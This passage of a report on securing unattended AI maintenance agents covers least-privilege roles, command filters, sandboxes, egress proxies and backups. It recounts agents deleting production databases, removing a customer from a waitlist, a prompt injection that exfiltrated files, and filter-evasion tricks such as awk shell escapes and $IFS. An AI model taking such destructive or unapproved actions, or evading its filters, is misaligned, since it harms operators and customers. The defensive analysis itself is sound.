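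The same goes for disk alarms. Nous Research's *Script-Only Cron Jobs* recommends running critical ones from the operating system's own timer, because the Hermes scheduler stops whenever its gateway is down.

The booking company could run its clean-up script at 02:00 and start the agent only if the disk is still nearly full or a job has failed. If that happened on one night in ten, and each run carried the assumed 1 in 1,000 risk, the yearly chance of serious damage would fall from about 31 to about 4 per cent. The real gain is smaller, because the skipped nights are quiet ones that carried little of the risk. But on about 330 nights a year, the agent would no longer read strangers' text or hold working credentials.

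### The booking company's job, rebuilt

For the remaining nights, the company creates a new operating-system account called `night_agent`, without administrator rights. The account can read the website's code and logs but can write only to its own working folder. On Linux, permission to delete a file normally comes from the folder that contains it, so marking the customer documents as read-only wouldn't protect them from deletion if the agent could write to their folder.

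The new account shouldn't be able to open those documents. The agent still needs to know what is filling the disk, so a script with wider rights writes a list of folder sizes before each run. An administrator can test the setup by running `find / -writable` under the new account to list the files and folders it can change. Installers sometimes leave files writable by every account, and the list will include these.

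The agent also needs some access to the database to fix failing jobs. Suppose the table `jobs` lists each job and its status, and `job_errors` holds the error messages. A third table, `calendar_feeds`, holds the web addresses from which the site imports bookings that customers made on other travel sites. An administrator sets up a *role*, PostgreSQL's term for a database account:

```sql
CREATE ROLE night_agent LOGIN;
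GRANT SELECT ON jobs, job_errors, calendar_feeds TO night_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (status) ON jobs TO night_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (feed_url) ON calendar_feeds TO night_agent;
```

`CREATE ROLE` creates an account that can connect but has no rights to the company's tables, unless someone has already granted rights to every role. `GRANT SELECT` lets it read the three tables, and each `GRANT UPDATE` lets it change one column. Deleting rows (`DELETE`) and emptying a table (`TRUNCATE`) require separate permissions, which this role lacks. Only a table's owner or an administrator can remove the table with `DROP`. If the agent sends `TRUNCATE jobs`, PostgreSQL returns "permission denied".

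The column names matter because permission to update a whole table is almost as dangerous as permission to delete from it. A single `UPDATE` without a condition could replace every guest's name with the same word. PostgreSQL also has a setting that makes a role's sessions read-only by default, but any session can switch it off, so it doesn't replace narrow grants.

An agent on the same machine as the database can connect without a password, because PostgreSQL can check which operating-system account is connecting. The agent then has no password to copy into a log. The script that starts the run can enable login for the agent's database role beforehand, then disable it and close any open connections afterwards.

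For outside services that require a token, the company should issue one that expires soon after the run and works in only one environment. At PocketOS, a token limited to staging could not have deleted a production volume, and a token that lasted an hour would probably have expired before the agent found it. A short lifetime makes a forgotten token less dangerous, but it doesn't prevent misuse during the run, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds.

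This agent doesn't need a cloud token. The company moves its existing token into a file that only the backup script's account can read, and protects the website's database password in the same way. The agent's program also has a key for calling the model. A separate service can add that key to each request, as Anthropic's Duet does with sign-in tokens.

An administrator's account owns the timer, the standing instruction, the agent's program and its settings. The agent can read these files but not change them. Adding `night_agent` to `/etc/cron.deny` stops it from creating cron jobs. Scripts that the scheduler runs need the same protection. In an ordinary Hermes chat, the agent can write a script, schedule it and later edit or remove the job. An agent that can edit a scheduled script can have its commands run later without involving the model or triggering a permission prompt.

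| Resource | Original job | Rebuilt job | Damage still possible |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Website code | Read, change and delete | Read | The agent reveals the code |
| Customer documents | Read, change and delete | No access | None directly |
| Database | Everything the website can do | Read three tables and update one column in each of two | A wrong calendar address, or a job that runs twice |
| Cloud account | Everything the token allows | No token | None directly |
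| Schedule and settings | Change | Read | Misleading notes in the working folder |
| Internet | Any address | Any address | The agent sends out anything it can read |

The internet row doesn't change because file and database permissions don't restrict outgoing connections. That requires a separate network limit.

The agent can also make mistakes in the database while staying within its permissions. Suppose the calendar import for one cottage fails because a travel site has changed its URLs. The agent finds what looks like the new URL and saves it, but it belongs to the cottage next door. The import succeeds, the first cottage's calendar fills with the wrong bookings, and two families may arrive for the same week.

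Write access to the `status` column lets the agent change prices indirectly. The agent can't edit a price directly, but it can set the failed price job back to "waiting". The program that runs the jobs has wider permissions, and it would then raise half the prices a second time. When the company works out what a permission allows, it therefore has to include what other programs will do in response.

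The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, reports that an AI assistant made changes in an Australian gym's booking system that its user hadn't approved. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it couldn't undo the removal. The user had asked for a booking, and the agency doesn't mention a schedule. A booking system should check whether a customer's account may change somebody else's place in the queue, whichever program sends the request. OWASP recommends more generally that the receiving system, rather than the model, decide whether an action is allowed.

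### Letting a fixed program apply the change

An agent with permission to update `feed_url` can save the wrong calendar address. If the agent can only propose the change, a fixed program can check the address before saving it.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent program that treats the model's output as a proposal, compares it with the operator's rules, and then allows it, refuses it or asks a person. In read-only mode, the program refuses any tool that isn't marked as read-only. It also refuses unknown tools and malformed requests. *Agentao* doesn't count written instructions to the model as a security boundary, and it doesn't claim any formal guarantee of safety.

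Outside read-only mode, the published procedure allows an action that matches no rule unless the tool itself requires confirmation. This would be risky for an agent running unattended at night, so the operator should add a final rule that refuses any action that no other rule matches.

The booking company can build a much smaller version. Instead of deleting `export_old`, the agent writes a request in its working folder:

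```json
{"action": "remove_export", "name": "export_old"}
```

A fixed program then reads the request under a different account. Before removing anything, it checks the following:

1. `remove_export` is one of the few actions the program supports.
2. `export_old` is in the program's own list of export folders. A request for `../uploads` fails here.
3. No other folder is mounted inside it. The program has to read the server's list of mounts for this. The deletion command has an option to stay on one file system, but that option can miss a mounted folder from the same disk.
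4. No running program has any of its files open.
5. Last night's backup contains a copy of the folder.

The program checks the facts directly and ignores any reason the agent gives. Citadelo, a security company, reports that OWASP's 2026 list recommends a similar pattern called "Claim-Check-Act", which separates generation from execution and verifies claims before acting on them.

The company can now withdraw both `UPDATE` permissions and let the program make those changes too. Before repeating a failed job, the program checks that it is on a list of jobs that are safe to repeat, which doesn't include the price increase. Before changing a cottage's calendar address, it downloads the new calendar and compares it with the bookings already imported for that cottage. If most of those bookings are missing from the new calendar, it keeps the old address and leaves the request for an employee. This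 check would probably have caught the neighbour's calendar.

Unlike a morning review, a program that checks the agent's requests before carrying them out works within seconds and needs nobody awake. But somebody has to write checks for each action, and they cover only the mistakes that person thought of. The program also needs the wide permissions that the agent no longer has, so a bug in it could do serious damage. It should therefore be short and treat every request as untrusted input, since planted text may have influenced what the agent wrote.

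### Filtering commands before they run

Many operators let the agent keep its shell but restrict which commands it can run. A *blocklist* refuses the commands it names and permits all others, while an *allowlist* permits only the commands it names. An allowlist is usually the better choice for unattended runs, because leaving a useful command off it only makes a repair fail, whereas leaving a dangerous command off a blocklist lets the agent run it.

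An allowlist of commands helps only if its entries are narrow, because many ordinary programs can start other programs. GTFOBins is a public catalogue of examples. The text-processing tool `awk` can open a shell with `awk 'BEGIN{system("/bin/sh")}'`, and so can the search tool `find` with its own options. An agent allowed to run either tool with any options can therefore run almost any command.

Linux can enforce a narrow permission through `sudo`, a tool that runs a command with another account's rights. For example, a `sudo` rule could let `night_agent` run only the exact command `systemctl restart booking-worker`, which restarts the program that runs the company's jobs.

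A checker can also examine each command just before it runs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built one for shell commands. It first rewrites a command into a plainer form, undoing common disguises. It then gives the command four risk scores between 0 and 1, for the kind of command, the files it touches, known dangerous patterns and its structure, and combines them:

total = 0.3 × kind + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

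CARE allows a command if its total score is below 0.15 and blocks it if the total is 0.35 or more. For totals in between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, and otherwise uses a language model to decide. In one example, a command arranged for another program to start when the shell closed. It scored 0.60 for the type of command and zero on everything else, so its total was 0.18. CARE passed it to the model, which correctly blocked it.

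The main test used 549 commands, of which 220 were dangerous and 329 were harmless. The researchers kept them separate from the commands they had used to tune the system. CARE did better overall than the other checkers they tried:

| Checker | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands blocked |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Blocklist of 22 text patterns | 17.3 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Four-layer defence designed for OpenClaw | 57.3 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
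| Language model judging every command | 67.3 per cent | 11.3 per cent |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety model | 82.3 per cent | 45.9 per cent |
| CARE with rules only | 75.9 per cent | 1.8 per cent |
| CARE with rules and a model | 75.9 per cent | 0.9 per cent |

CARE also barely hindered ordinary work. On 300 harmless shell tasks, an agent solved 57.00 per cent with the full version of CARE and 57.33 per cent without any checker.

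But CARE missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1 per cent of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would catch about 76 of them, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones. More than half of its blocks would therefore be mistakes. At those rates, if the booking company's agent gave 20 commands a night, it would get a dangerous one past CARE about every three weeks. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and probably too high for a maintenance agent that nobody is attacking.

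Another test used 600 commands that a language model had written in response to requests for attacks. Without a checker, 74.8 per cent of them ran successfully in an isolated environment. With CARE's rules alone, the figure was 37.3 per cent. Adding a model to judge the commands raised it to 52.5 per cent, because the model allowed some commands that the rules had flagged. The same model had generated the commands, which may have affected the result. Still, the result supports using the rules alone on an unattended server, where a mistaken refusal usually does less damage than a harmful command.

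These tests may reveal little about honest mistakes, because most of the dangerous commands came from collections of simulated attacks. One of them was `rm -rf /var/log/*`, which deletes the server's logs. An agent trying to free disk space might propose nearly the same command, and deciding whether to allow it requires knowing what the operator wants. CARE doesn't receive the operator's instruction or the rest of the session. It also judges each command separately, so it isn't designed to stop a harmful sequence, such as downloading a file, making it executable and running it. Liu and colleagues describe the tool as partial risk reduction that operators should combine with a sandbox and other protections.

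### Why the text of a command is a weak boundary

The same action can be written in many ways. The command `x=rm; $x -r export_old` deletes a folder, but a filter that searches for the text `rm -r` won't catch it. Liu and colleagues cite a fault in versions of Claude Code before 1.0.93. Its check for read-only commands could miss a harmful command that used abbreviated options or `$IFS`, a shell variable that can stand in for a space. To exploit this reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted text into the model's input.

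The same command can also have different effects. Deleting `export_old` can delete customer uploads if they are bind-mounted inside it. CARE follows symbolic links (files that point to another location) to find out what a command would change. This step wouldn't reveal the uploads, because a bind mount isn't a symbolic link.

An operating system checks the action, whichever program requests it. The agent can delete a file with `rm`, `find` or a Python script, but each sends Linux a request to remove a name from a folder, and Linux checks whether the account may do that. PostgreSQL likewise checks a role's rights however the command reached it, and a cloud provider can check a token's rights whether the request came from `curl` or another program.

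These limits may be too broad for the job, as the PocketOS token was, and none of them can check whether a permitted change is a good idea. A command filter is therefore still a useful addition. It can stop some mistakes that the permissions allow, and its record of blocked commands shows the operator what the agent has tried to do.

### What official guidance recommends

Security bodies broadly agree on these principles. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten categories of risk, including misuse of legitimate tools and abuse of identities and privileges. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list extends least privilege to "least agency", giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Aikido, a security vendor, summarizes the list's remedies for identity abuse as short-lived credentials,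 permissions limited to one task and a separate identity for each agent.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the Replit deletion as an example of "rogue agents", a category that covers concealment and self-directed action. That label is little help in preventing similar deletions, because the shared database exposed the live records regardless of why the agent ran the command.

OWASP also keeps a broader list of risks for applications built on language models. For its new edition, OWASP (2026) compared experts' views with thousands of recorded incidents and placed excessive agency third. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says this is the risk where expert opinion most clearly matches the incident record. Citadelo reports instead that OWASP has the most confidence in the second entry, the disclosure of sensitive information. Prompt injection comes first, although Infosecurity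 Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that it has caused relatively few recorded incidents. The ranking therefore reflects professional judgement as well as incident counts, and the booking company can't use it to estimate how likely its own agent is to cause an accident.

In May 2026, six national agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; NCSC-NZ, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, they advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. They say organisations should ideally use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material. The original booking job clearly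 doesn't meet that standard. The rebuilt one comes closer, but it still runs on the server that holds every customer's records.

In February 2026, the cyber-security centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations could identify software and AI agents and authorize their actions. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before they deploy it.

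The guidance favours narrow access and, in several cases, a separate identity for the agent. With its own identity, an agent doesn't inherit an employee's rights, and the server's records show which actions it took. That the issuing bodies agree isn't evidence of how much damage these limits prevent. Some of the advice needs little testing, because a database role without the right to empty a table can't empty it. Evidence matters more for advice such as "low-risk tasks only", because the operator has to judge how dangerous a task is.

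### What narrow permissions cost

One objection to narrow permissions is that they prevent the agent from handling faults that nobody foresaw, which is its main advantage. If the company can list every permitted repair, it could almost write a script for each one.

That is partly true, but choosing a repair is often harder than carrying it out. Restarting a program takes one command, while working out that it needs a restart may mean comparing several logs and looking up an unfamiliar error. The rebuilt agent can still do that work, then restart the job program, request the removal of an old export, retry a safe job or propose a new calendar address. Both of last winter's outages came from a full disk, so rotating the logs and removing old exports might well have prevented them. If the database itself had filled the disk, the site would have stayed down until morning, but the agent's diagnosis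 would have been ready when an employee arrived.

The booking company can also widen the permissions as it learns more. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing autonomy only as confidence and safeguards mature. The most useful evidence would be the requests that the fixed program refused. If the agent has proposed the same sensible repair on five nights, an employee can add that action with its own checks. The company can also remove permissions that the agent hasn't used for a season.

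A list of permitted actions can't cover every repair. Rebuilding a damaged table, for example, requires permission to replace it, and a fixed program can't easily check whether the agent's new version is right. If a table is damaged at 02:00, the company has to either wait for an employee or give the agent enough access to make the damage worse.

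## What can a sandbox contain, and what must be made reversible?

The rebuilt booking job still lets the agent connect to any internet address, and it relies on an administrator to have found every file that installers left open to all accounts. A sandbox can close both gaps by limiting which files and addresses the agent's commands can reach.

### From process limits to virtual machines

The lightest sandboxes use limits built into Linux. *Landlock* lets a program restrict itself to certain folders and network ports. The program can tighten these limits later but can't loosen them, and they also apply to any program it starts. *Seccomp* filters system calls, the requests a program sends to the *kernel* (the core of the operating system) to open a file or make a connection. A seccomp filter can refuse a whole type of call, but it can't check which file the call names, so developers often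 combine it with Landlock. The confined program still shares the kernel with everything else on the server.

A *container* gives a program its own file tree, process list and network connection. The program can't reach the server's other files unless the operator mounts them inside. But the program's system calls go to the server's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the agent escape. gVisor, a Google tool, puts a second kernel between the container and the server's kernel, which makes an escape harder but slows system calls and causes problems for some software. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, when Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, it does so in a gVisor container whose files last only for the session.

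A *virtual machine* has its own kernel, so an agent that took over the whole virtual machine would still need a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the server underneath. Anthropic chose this design for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because few office workers can judge a shell command. But Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's program outside and kept only code execution inside. Security software on the host also can't see inside the virtual machine, and administrators have to export its logs afterwards.

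Wang and Zheng (2026) give approximate startup times for these approaches in *Sandlock*, but their published benchmarks cover only their own tool and Docker, the most common container program.

| Isolation | What it blocks | What the agent still shares with the server | Startup time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Landlock and seccomp, as used in Sandlock | Files, connections and system calls outside the rules | The kernel | 6 milliseconds |
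| Docker container | Files, processes and networks outside the container | The kernel and any mounted folders | 300 milliseconds |
| gVisor container | The same, plus most direct contact with the server's kernel | A small part of the kernel and any mounted folders | 200 milliseconds |
| Firecracker, a small virtual machine | Everything outside the virtual machine | The hardware, the hypervisor and any connected storage | 100 milliseconds |

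The booking company can choose the strongest isolation it knows how to maintain, because sandbox startup time matters little in a nightly run. If each of 20 commands waited 300 milliseconds for a new sandbox, the run would take six seconds longer. Those waits matter more to a programmer working with an assistant that opens a new sandbox for every command. Maintenance is the larger burden for the company. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. If the company adds a job with its own log folder and forgets to mount that folder, the agent can't diagnose the job when it fails.

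### Controlling outgoing connections

The usual tool for egress control is a *filtering proxy*, a program that makes connections on the agent's behalf and refuses any address that isn't on an allowlist. Anthropic's manual for the Claude Code sandbox describes how this works on Linux:

1. The sandboxed command runs in a separate network area with no connection to the outside.
2. Settings in the command's environment direct web requests to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox.
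3. The proxy compares the requested host name with the allowlist. By default it also refuses most names that lead back to the server itself.
4. If the name passes, the proxy makes the connection and relays the data.

Because the command has no other route out, a tool that ignores the proxy can't connect at all.

The proxy normally checks only the name of the destination, since encryption hides the content. Anthropic learned from a report about Cowork that this check can miss data theft. In the demonstration, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork has to connect to Anthropic to work. Anthropic has since introduced a proxy that accepts only requests that use the session's own token.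 It now advises treating an allowed domain as permission to use every function available there.

An internal exercise at Anthropic showed why the limit has to be outside the model. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instruction came from the user, there was no obvious reason for the model to refuse it or for a classifier to flag it. Blocking access to either the file or the address would have kept the credentials from being sent every time.

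File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and then reach the network. On the booking company's server, for example, an agent without network access might add a line to an administrator's startup file. The next time the administrator logged in, that line would run outside the sandbox, with the administrator's rights and network access.

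The booking company could limit its allowlist to the model's maker and a few documentation sites. The agent then couldn't look up an unfamiliar error on other sites, such as forums, which would make some repairs harder. But it would also read much less text from strangers, which could carry a prompt injection.

### The sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap, an existing tool, on Linux and the equivalent feature on macOS. By default, commands can write only in the working folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent. That figure measures convenience, not how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped or how many of the missing prompts someone would have refused.

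Some of the default settings suit a person at a keyboard better than a nightly job. According to Anthropic, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. Commands inside can read almost the whole computer, including files of credentials. When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside, and in the mode that bypasses permission checks this second attempt needs nobody's approval. The following settings remove the two ways out:

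```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

With `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code exits if the sandbox can't start. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false stops the agent from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. An operator still has to block the credential files and set a strict allowlist, so that the proxy blocks unknown addresses without prompting for approval.

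Even then, the sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow the permission rules instead, so the fetch tool may still reach an address that the proxy blocks. Putting the whole agent program inside a container or virtual machine is safer for an unattended run.

### Sandlock

Sandlock, published in May 2026, is designed to offer most of a container's protection without administrator rights or container setup. Wang and Zheng divide its rules by when they can be decided. Landlock or seccomp enforces rules inside the kernel if they can be decided before a command starts, such as which folders it may read. A supervising program handles rules that depend on what the command does, and can check the address of each connection or the path of a web request. It can also tighten the rules during a run, for example by cutting off the network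 once an installation has finished. If neither layer can check an operation reliably, Sandlock blocks it.

An operator can also divide a task into stages with different rights. One stage might read private data without a network connection, then pass its result to a second stage that has a connection but can't open the data. This separates the conditions that make data theft possible, although a stage misled by planted text can still pass on harmful content.

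Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Redis, a common database program, ran equally fast inside and outside it, within the variation between runs. When the supervisor had to check every network message, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20, a delay that would be unnoticeable next to a call to a language model.

The evidence that Sandlock confines programs is weaker. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file, connecting to a host that wasn't on the list and starting too many processes. All ten gave the result the rules required. These checks show that the features work as described, but they don't show that Sandlock would withstand an agent or attacker trying to escape. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, the company behind the project.

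Sandlock assumes a sound kernel, so Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threat model. They also exclude attackers who already have administrator rights, deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources, and side channels, which leak data through effects such as timing. They recommend a small virtual machine instead when hostile customers share one machine. Sandlock won't start on Linux kernels older than 6.12, which rules out the default kernel of Ubuntu 24.04.

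### The opening that the job needs

A sandbox can't protect a resource the job has to change. If the agent must write to the live database, the operator has to open a connection to it, and the sandbox will let mistaken changes through along with correct ones. Safety then depends on what the database role allows and whether somebody can undo the change.

In practice, this opening can become much wider than the job requires. Most database programs don't use the proxy, so they can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to an allowed host. Anthropic suggests running the script that needs the database outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access. The agent may be able to edit that script if it is in the working folder, so Anthropic advises having a person approve each run, but nobody is available to do that when a job runs at 02:00. The booking company's fixed program is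 better because the agent can't change its code.

In February 2026, an agent used such an opening to delete the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering and machine learning. The founder, Grigorev, describes the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was supervising the session, working with Claude Code and reading its messages. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* reports that he also knew the tool involved well, since he teaches it in his courses.

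That tool was Terraform, which creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a *state file*, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed there.

On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform, although the agent had recommended keeping them separate. He had recently changed computers, and the state file, Terraform's record of existing resources, was still on the old one, so Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of resources and stopped the process.

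Grigorev then asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He didn't notice the agent unpack the folder and replace the current state file with the old one. The agent then said it would use `terraform destroy`, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the resources individually. He thought this sounded logical and let it continue. But the state file now described the course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, servers and network.

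The deletion happened because the agent brought back an old state file and nobody checked what the next command would remove. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to an earlier set-up mistake on a new laptop. The missing state file started the trouble, but by itself it led only to duplicates. Terraform can list what a destroy command would remove, without deleting anything, through `terraform plan -destroy`.

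A sandbox would probably not have prevented this. The agent had to reach AWS for its task, and the destructive requests went to the same service with the same credentials as the harmless ones. Separate credentials for the new website could have kept the course platform out of reach.

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and course rankings. Grigorev bought a faster support plan, which added about 10 per cent to his cloud bill. AWS confirmed that the request had also deleted the database's automatic snapshots, but its staff found one that he couldn't see from his own account. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in one table.

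### Working on a copy

One way to limit the damage is to have the agent change a copy, and to apply the changes to the original only after checking them. For files, Sandlock can store a command's changes separately and leave the originals unchanged. When the command ends, the operator can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection.

A live database is harder, because customers keep booking while the agent works on the copy. Replacing the original with the repaired copy would erase those bookings. Instead, the agent can produce a list of changes, and a fixed program can apply each one only if the live value is still what it was in the copy. Suppose the agent proposes to finish the interrupted price increase, and cottage 61 cost 100 pounds when the company made the copy. The program would send this command:

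```sql
UPDATE cottages SET price = 105 WHERE id = 61 AND price = 100;
```

If an employee has changed the price since then, the condition fails and PostgreSQL reports that it updated no rows. The program can put the whole list in one transaction and cancel everything if any change fails. Running the list twice does no harm, because after the first run none of the prices matches its old value.

This check confirms that the data hasn't changed, but it doesn't test whether the new price is right. The program should also refuse any increase above, say, 10 per cent. The rebuilt agent can't read customer records, but a full copy of the database would give it access to all of them, so the company should remove names and contact details from the copy first.

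### A filesystem that holds back changes

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, presented at an operating-systems conference in 2026, proposes a filesystem that does this automatically. The paper draws on 290 reports dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 207 of them, the agent caused harm or somebody demonstrated an attack. Where the reports described the kind of damage, 44 per cent involved overwriting or corrupting files, 39 per cent deletion and 17 per cent leaked secrets. In 42 per cent, the harm went beyond the project folder.

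Among the cases with a known outcome, 40 per cent ended in permanent loss of some or all of the data. Another 29 per cent took substantial work to recover, and 31 per cent were easy to reverse. These figures probably overstate permanent loss, because people who restore a file in a minute seldom report it. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, so an operator can't count on it to start the recovery.

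Many developers rely on Git to undo changes, but Git doesn't record files that the project excludes, often because they contain passwords or are large. The agent can also delete Git's history, which is stored in an ordinary folder.

The proposed system, YoloFS, runs the agent on top of the real filesystem and works in three ways:

- **Staging.** When the agent creates, changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately. The agent's commands behave as if the change had happened, but the real files stay the same until the user accepts it. The agent can't accept its own changes.
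- **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS saves the state and gives the agent a list of the files that the command changed. The agent can return to an earlier state and try something else.
- **Permissions by location.** When a command tries to open a protected file, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user. If nobody answers in time, it refuses.

The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage. For example, a program meant to check code for errors also deleted source files. Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, including a set-up script that overwrote the project's settings, but the real files remained safe because the changes were still waiting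 for review.

On 112 routine file operations, the agent succeeded 99 per cent of the time with YoloFS and 98 per cent without it, and it needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easier to spot than they would be on a full server.

YoloFS suits a programmer who reviews the result at the end of a session. In a nightly job, the agent's repair would wait until morning unless a checking script accepted it. Meanwhile, the website would keep using and changing the real files, so the script would have to confirm that they were unchanged before installing the agent's versions. YoloFS also covers only files, so if the agent sends a command to a database program running outside it, the database changes immediately.

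### Snapshots and delayed deletion

Taking a snapshot before each run is simpler. A script running under another account creates the snapshot at 01:55, checks that it exists and only then lets the agent start. Some Linux filesystems can create a snapshot in seconds because they keep the old data in place and write later changes elsewhere.

Restoring a snapshot is harder than taking one. If the company discovers a mistake at 08:00 and returns the whole server to its state at 01:55, it loses every booking made in between. It is usually better to restore the snapshot beside the live system and copy back only the damaged rows or files. PostgreSQL can also keep a continuous record of changes, which an administrator can use to build a second copy of the database as it stood just before the mistaken command.

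Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway applies a 48-hour delay, and the booking company's fixed program could move an old export to a holding folder for two weeks. But moving the export within the same disk frees no space. Local snapshots and staging don't either, because they keep the files on the disk. An agent that has to clear a full disk therefore needs a copy of the files somewhere else before it deletes them, which is why the fixed program checks last night's backup first.

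A ban on deletion also doesn't stop an agent from destroying data by overwriting it. Anthropic's Cowork has a mode that lets the agent read and change files in a folder but not delete them. That would stop `rm`, but an agent could still replace a document's contents with an empty line. Storage that keeps earlier versions protects against both deletion and overwriting, and Grigorev turned on versioning for his new backups.

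Grigorev also enabled deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, each of which now blocks deletion of the database until someone turns its protection off. He notes that anyone with the right credentials can do that with a command. An agent trying to get around the block might do it too, so its credentials shouldn't include permission to turn the protection off.

### Backups that the agent can't reach

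At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, deleting the live data also removed the backups that the customer could reach. Only the hosting company could restore the data, and neither customer could have counted on that. The booking company should keep at least one set of backups in a separate cloud account that has its own password, and the server should hold no credentials for that account. A machine in that account can log in to the server with read-only access and copy the data. If the server sends the backups instead, its token should let it add new files but not delete or replace old ones.

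How long to keep backups depends on how long a mistake might go unnoticed. In Wu's personal-assistant system, some silent failures lasted up to 60 days. If the booking company kept 14 daily backups and discovered a damaged table 20 days after the damage, every copy would contain it. Also keeping one backup a month for a year would add only 12 copies.

A backup is useful only if someone can restore it. Grigorev admits he had never fully tested his. AWS now makes its automatic backup at 02:00 each night, and about an hour later a script builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. The script runs a simple query to check that the database works, then stops it and deletes the previous day's copy. This leaves DataTalks.Club with a recently tested replacement that it could start in an emergency.

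The booking company's test should also look for yesterday's last booking and open a few customer documents, because counting the rows of one table would not reveal that the backup was a week old. Grigorev mentions backups outside Terraform's control but doesn't mention keeping them in a separate AWS account. He was only considering separate accounts for development and production on the new website, so one set of powerful credentials might still be able to delete both the course database and its backups.

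### Effects that no snapshot reverses

Restoring the server doesn't recall emails it has already sent, and can cause it to send them again. Suppose the agent repairs the job that sends booking confirmations, and 40 messages go out before an employee restores the previous night's database. The restored records show those messages as unsent, so the job sends them again. An administrator should therefore pause all jobs that contact outsiders before restoring anything, and compare the restored records with the email provider's before resuming those jobs.

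A payment can be equally hard to take back. The company can refund a customer it charged twice, but the refund is a new transaction, and the customer may already have missed a rent payment. If the agent sends a cottage owner's money to the wrong account, getting it back may require the recipient's cooperation.

If the agent leaks a password, the company can change it so that the old one no longer works, but it can't undo a leak of guests' names, addresses and travel dates. Anthropic also warns that isolation doesn't change what the agent's program sends to the model, so a script should remove personal details from the logs before the agent opens them.

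The available protection for such actions is to hold them back. Wang and Zheng suggest extending Sandlock to store outgoing web requests and release them only after the operator's program accepts the rest of the work. They have not built this, and it would not suit requests whose answers the agent needs before it can continue. The booking company could give the agent an email outbox that an employee checks at 08:00. The company would give the agent no way to make payments. For urgent messages, such as a warning that a storm has closed the road, the fixed program could send a text that an employee wrote in advance, and only to guests due to arrive that day.

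## Who is responsible when an unattended agent does damage?

A backup can't undo the leak of a guest list or a payment to the wrong account, so somebody has to bear the loss. A person or company can be responsible in the sense that they contributed to the damage, should have acted differently, or have to pay. Each sense can apply to a different party. An employee who creates a cloud token may contribute to a deletion without being careless, and her employer may still have to pay for it.

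### The parties between the timer and the database

Suppose the booking company's original agent, which has the website's database password and no permission prompts, deletes the live bookings at 02:00. Several parties could have prevented this:

| Party | What it controls | What it could have done |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Whoever wrote the instruction and set the timer | The task and the hour | Named the jobs to fix, and run the agent when someone was at work |
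| Whoever issued the credential | What the password or token permits | Created a database role that can't delete bookings |
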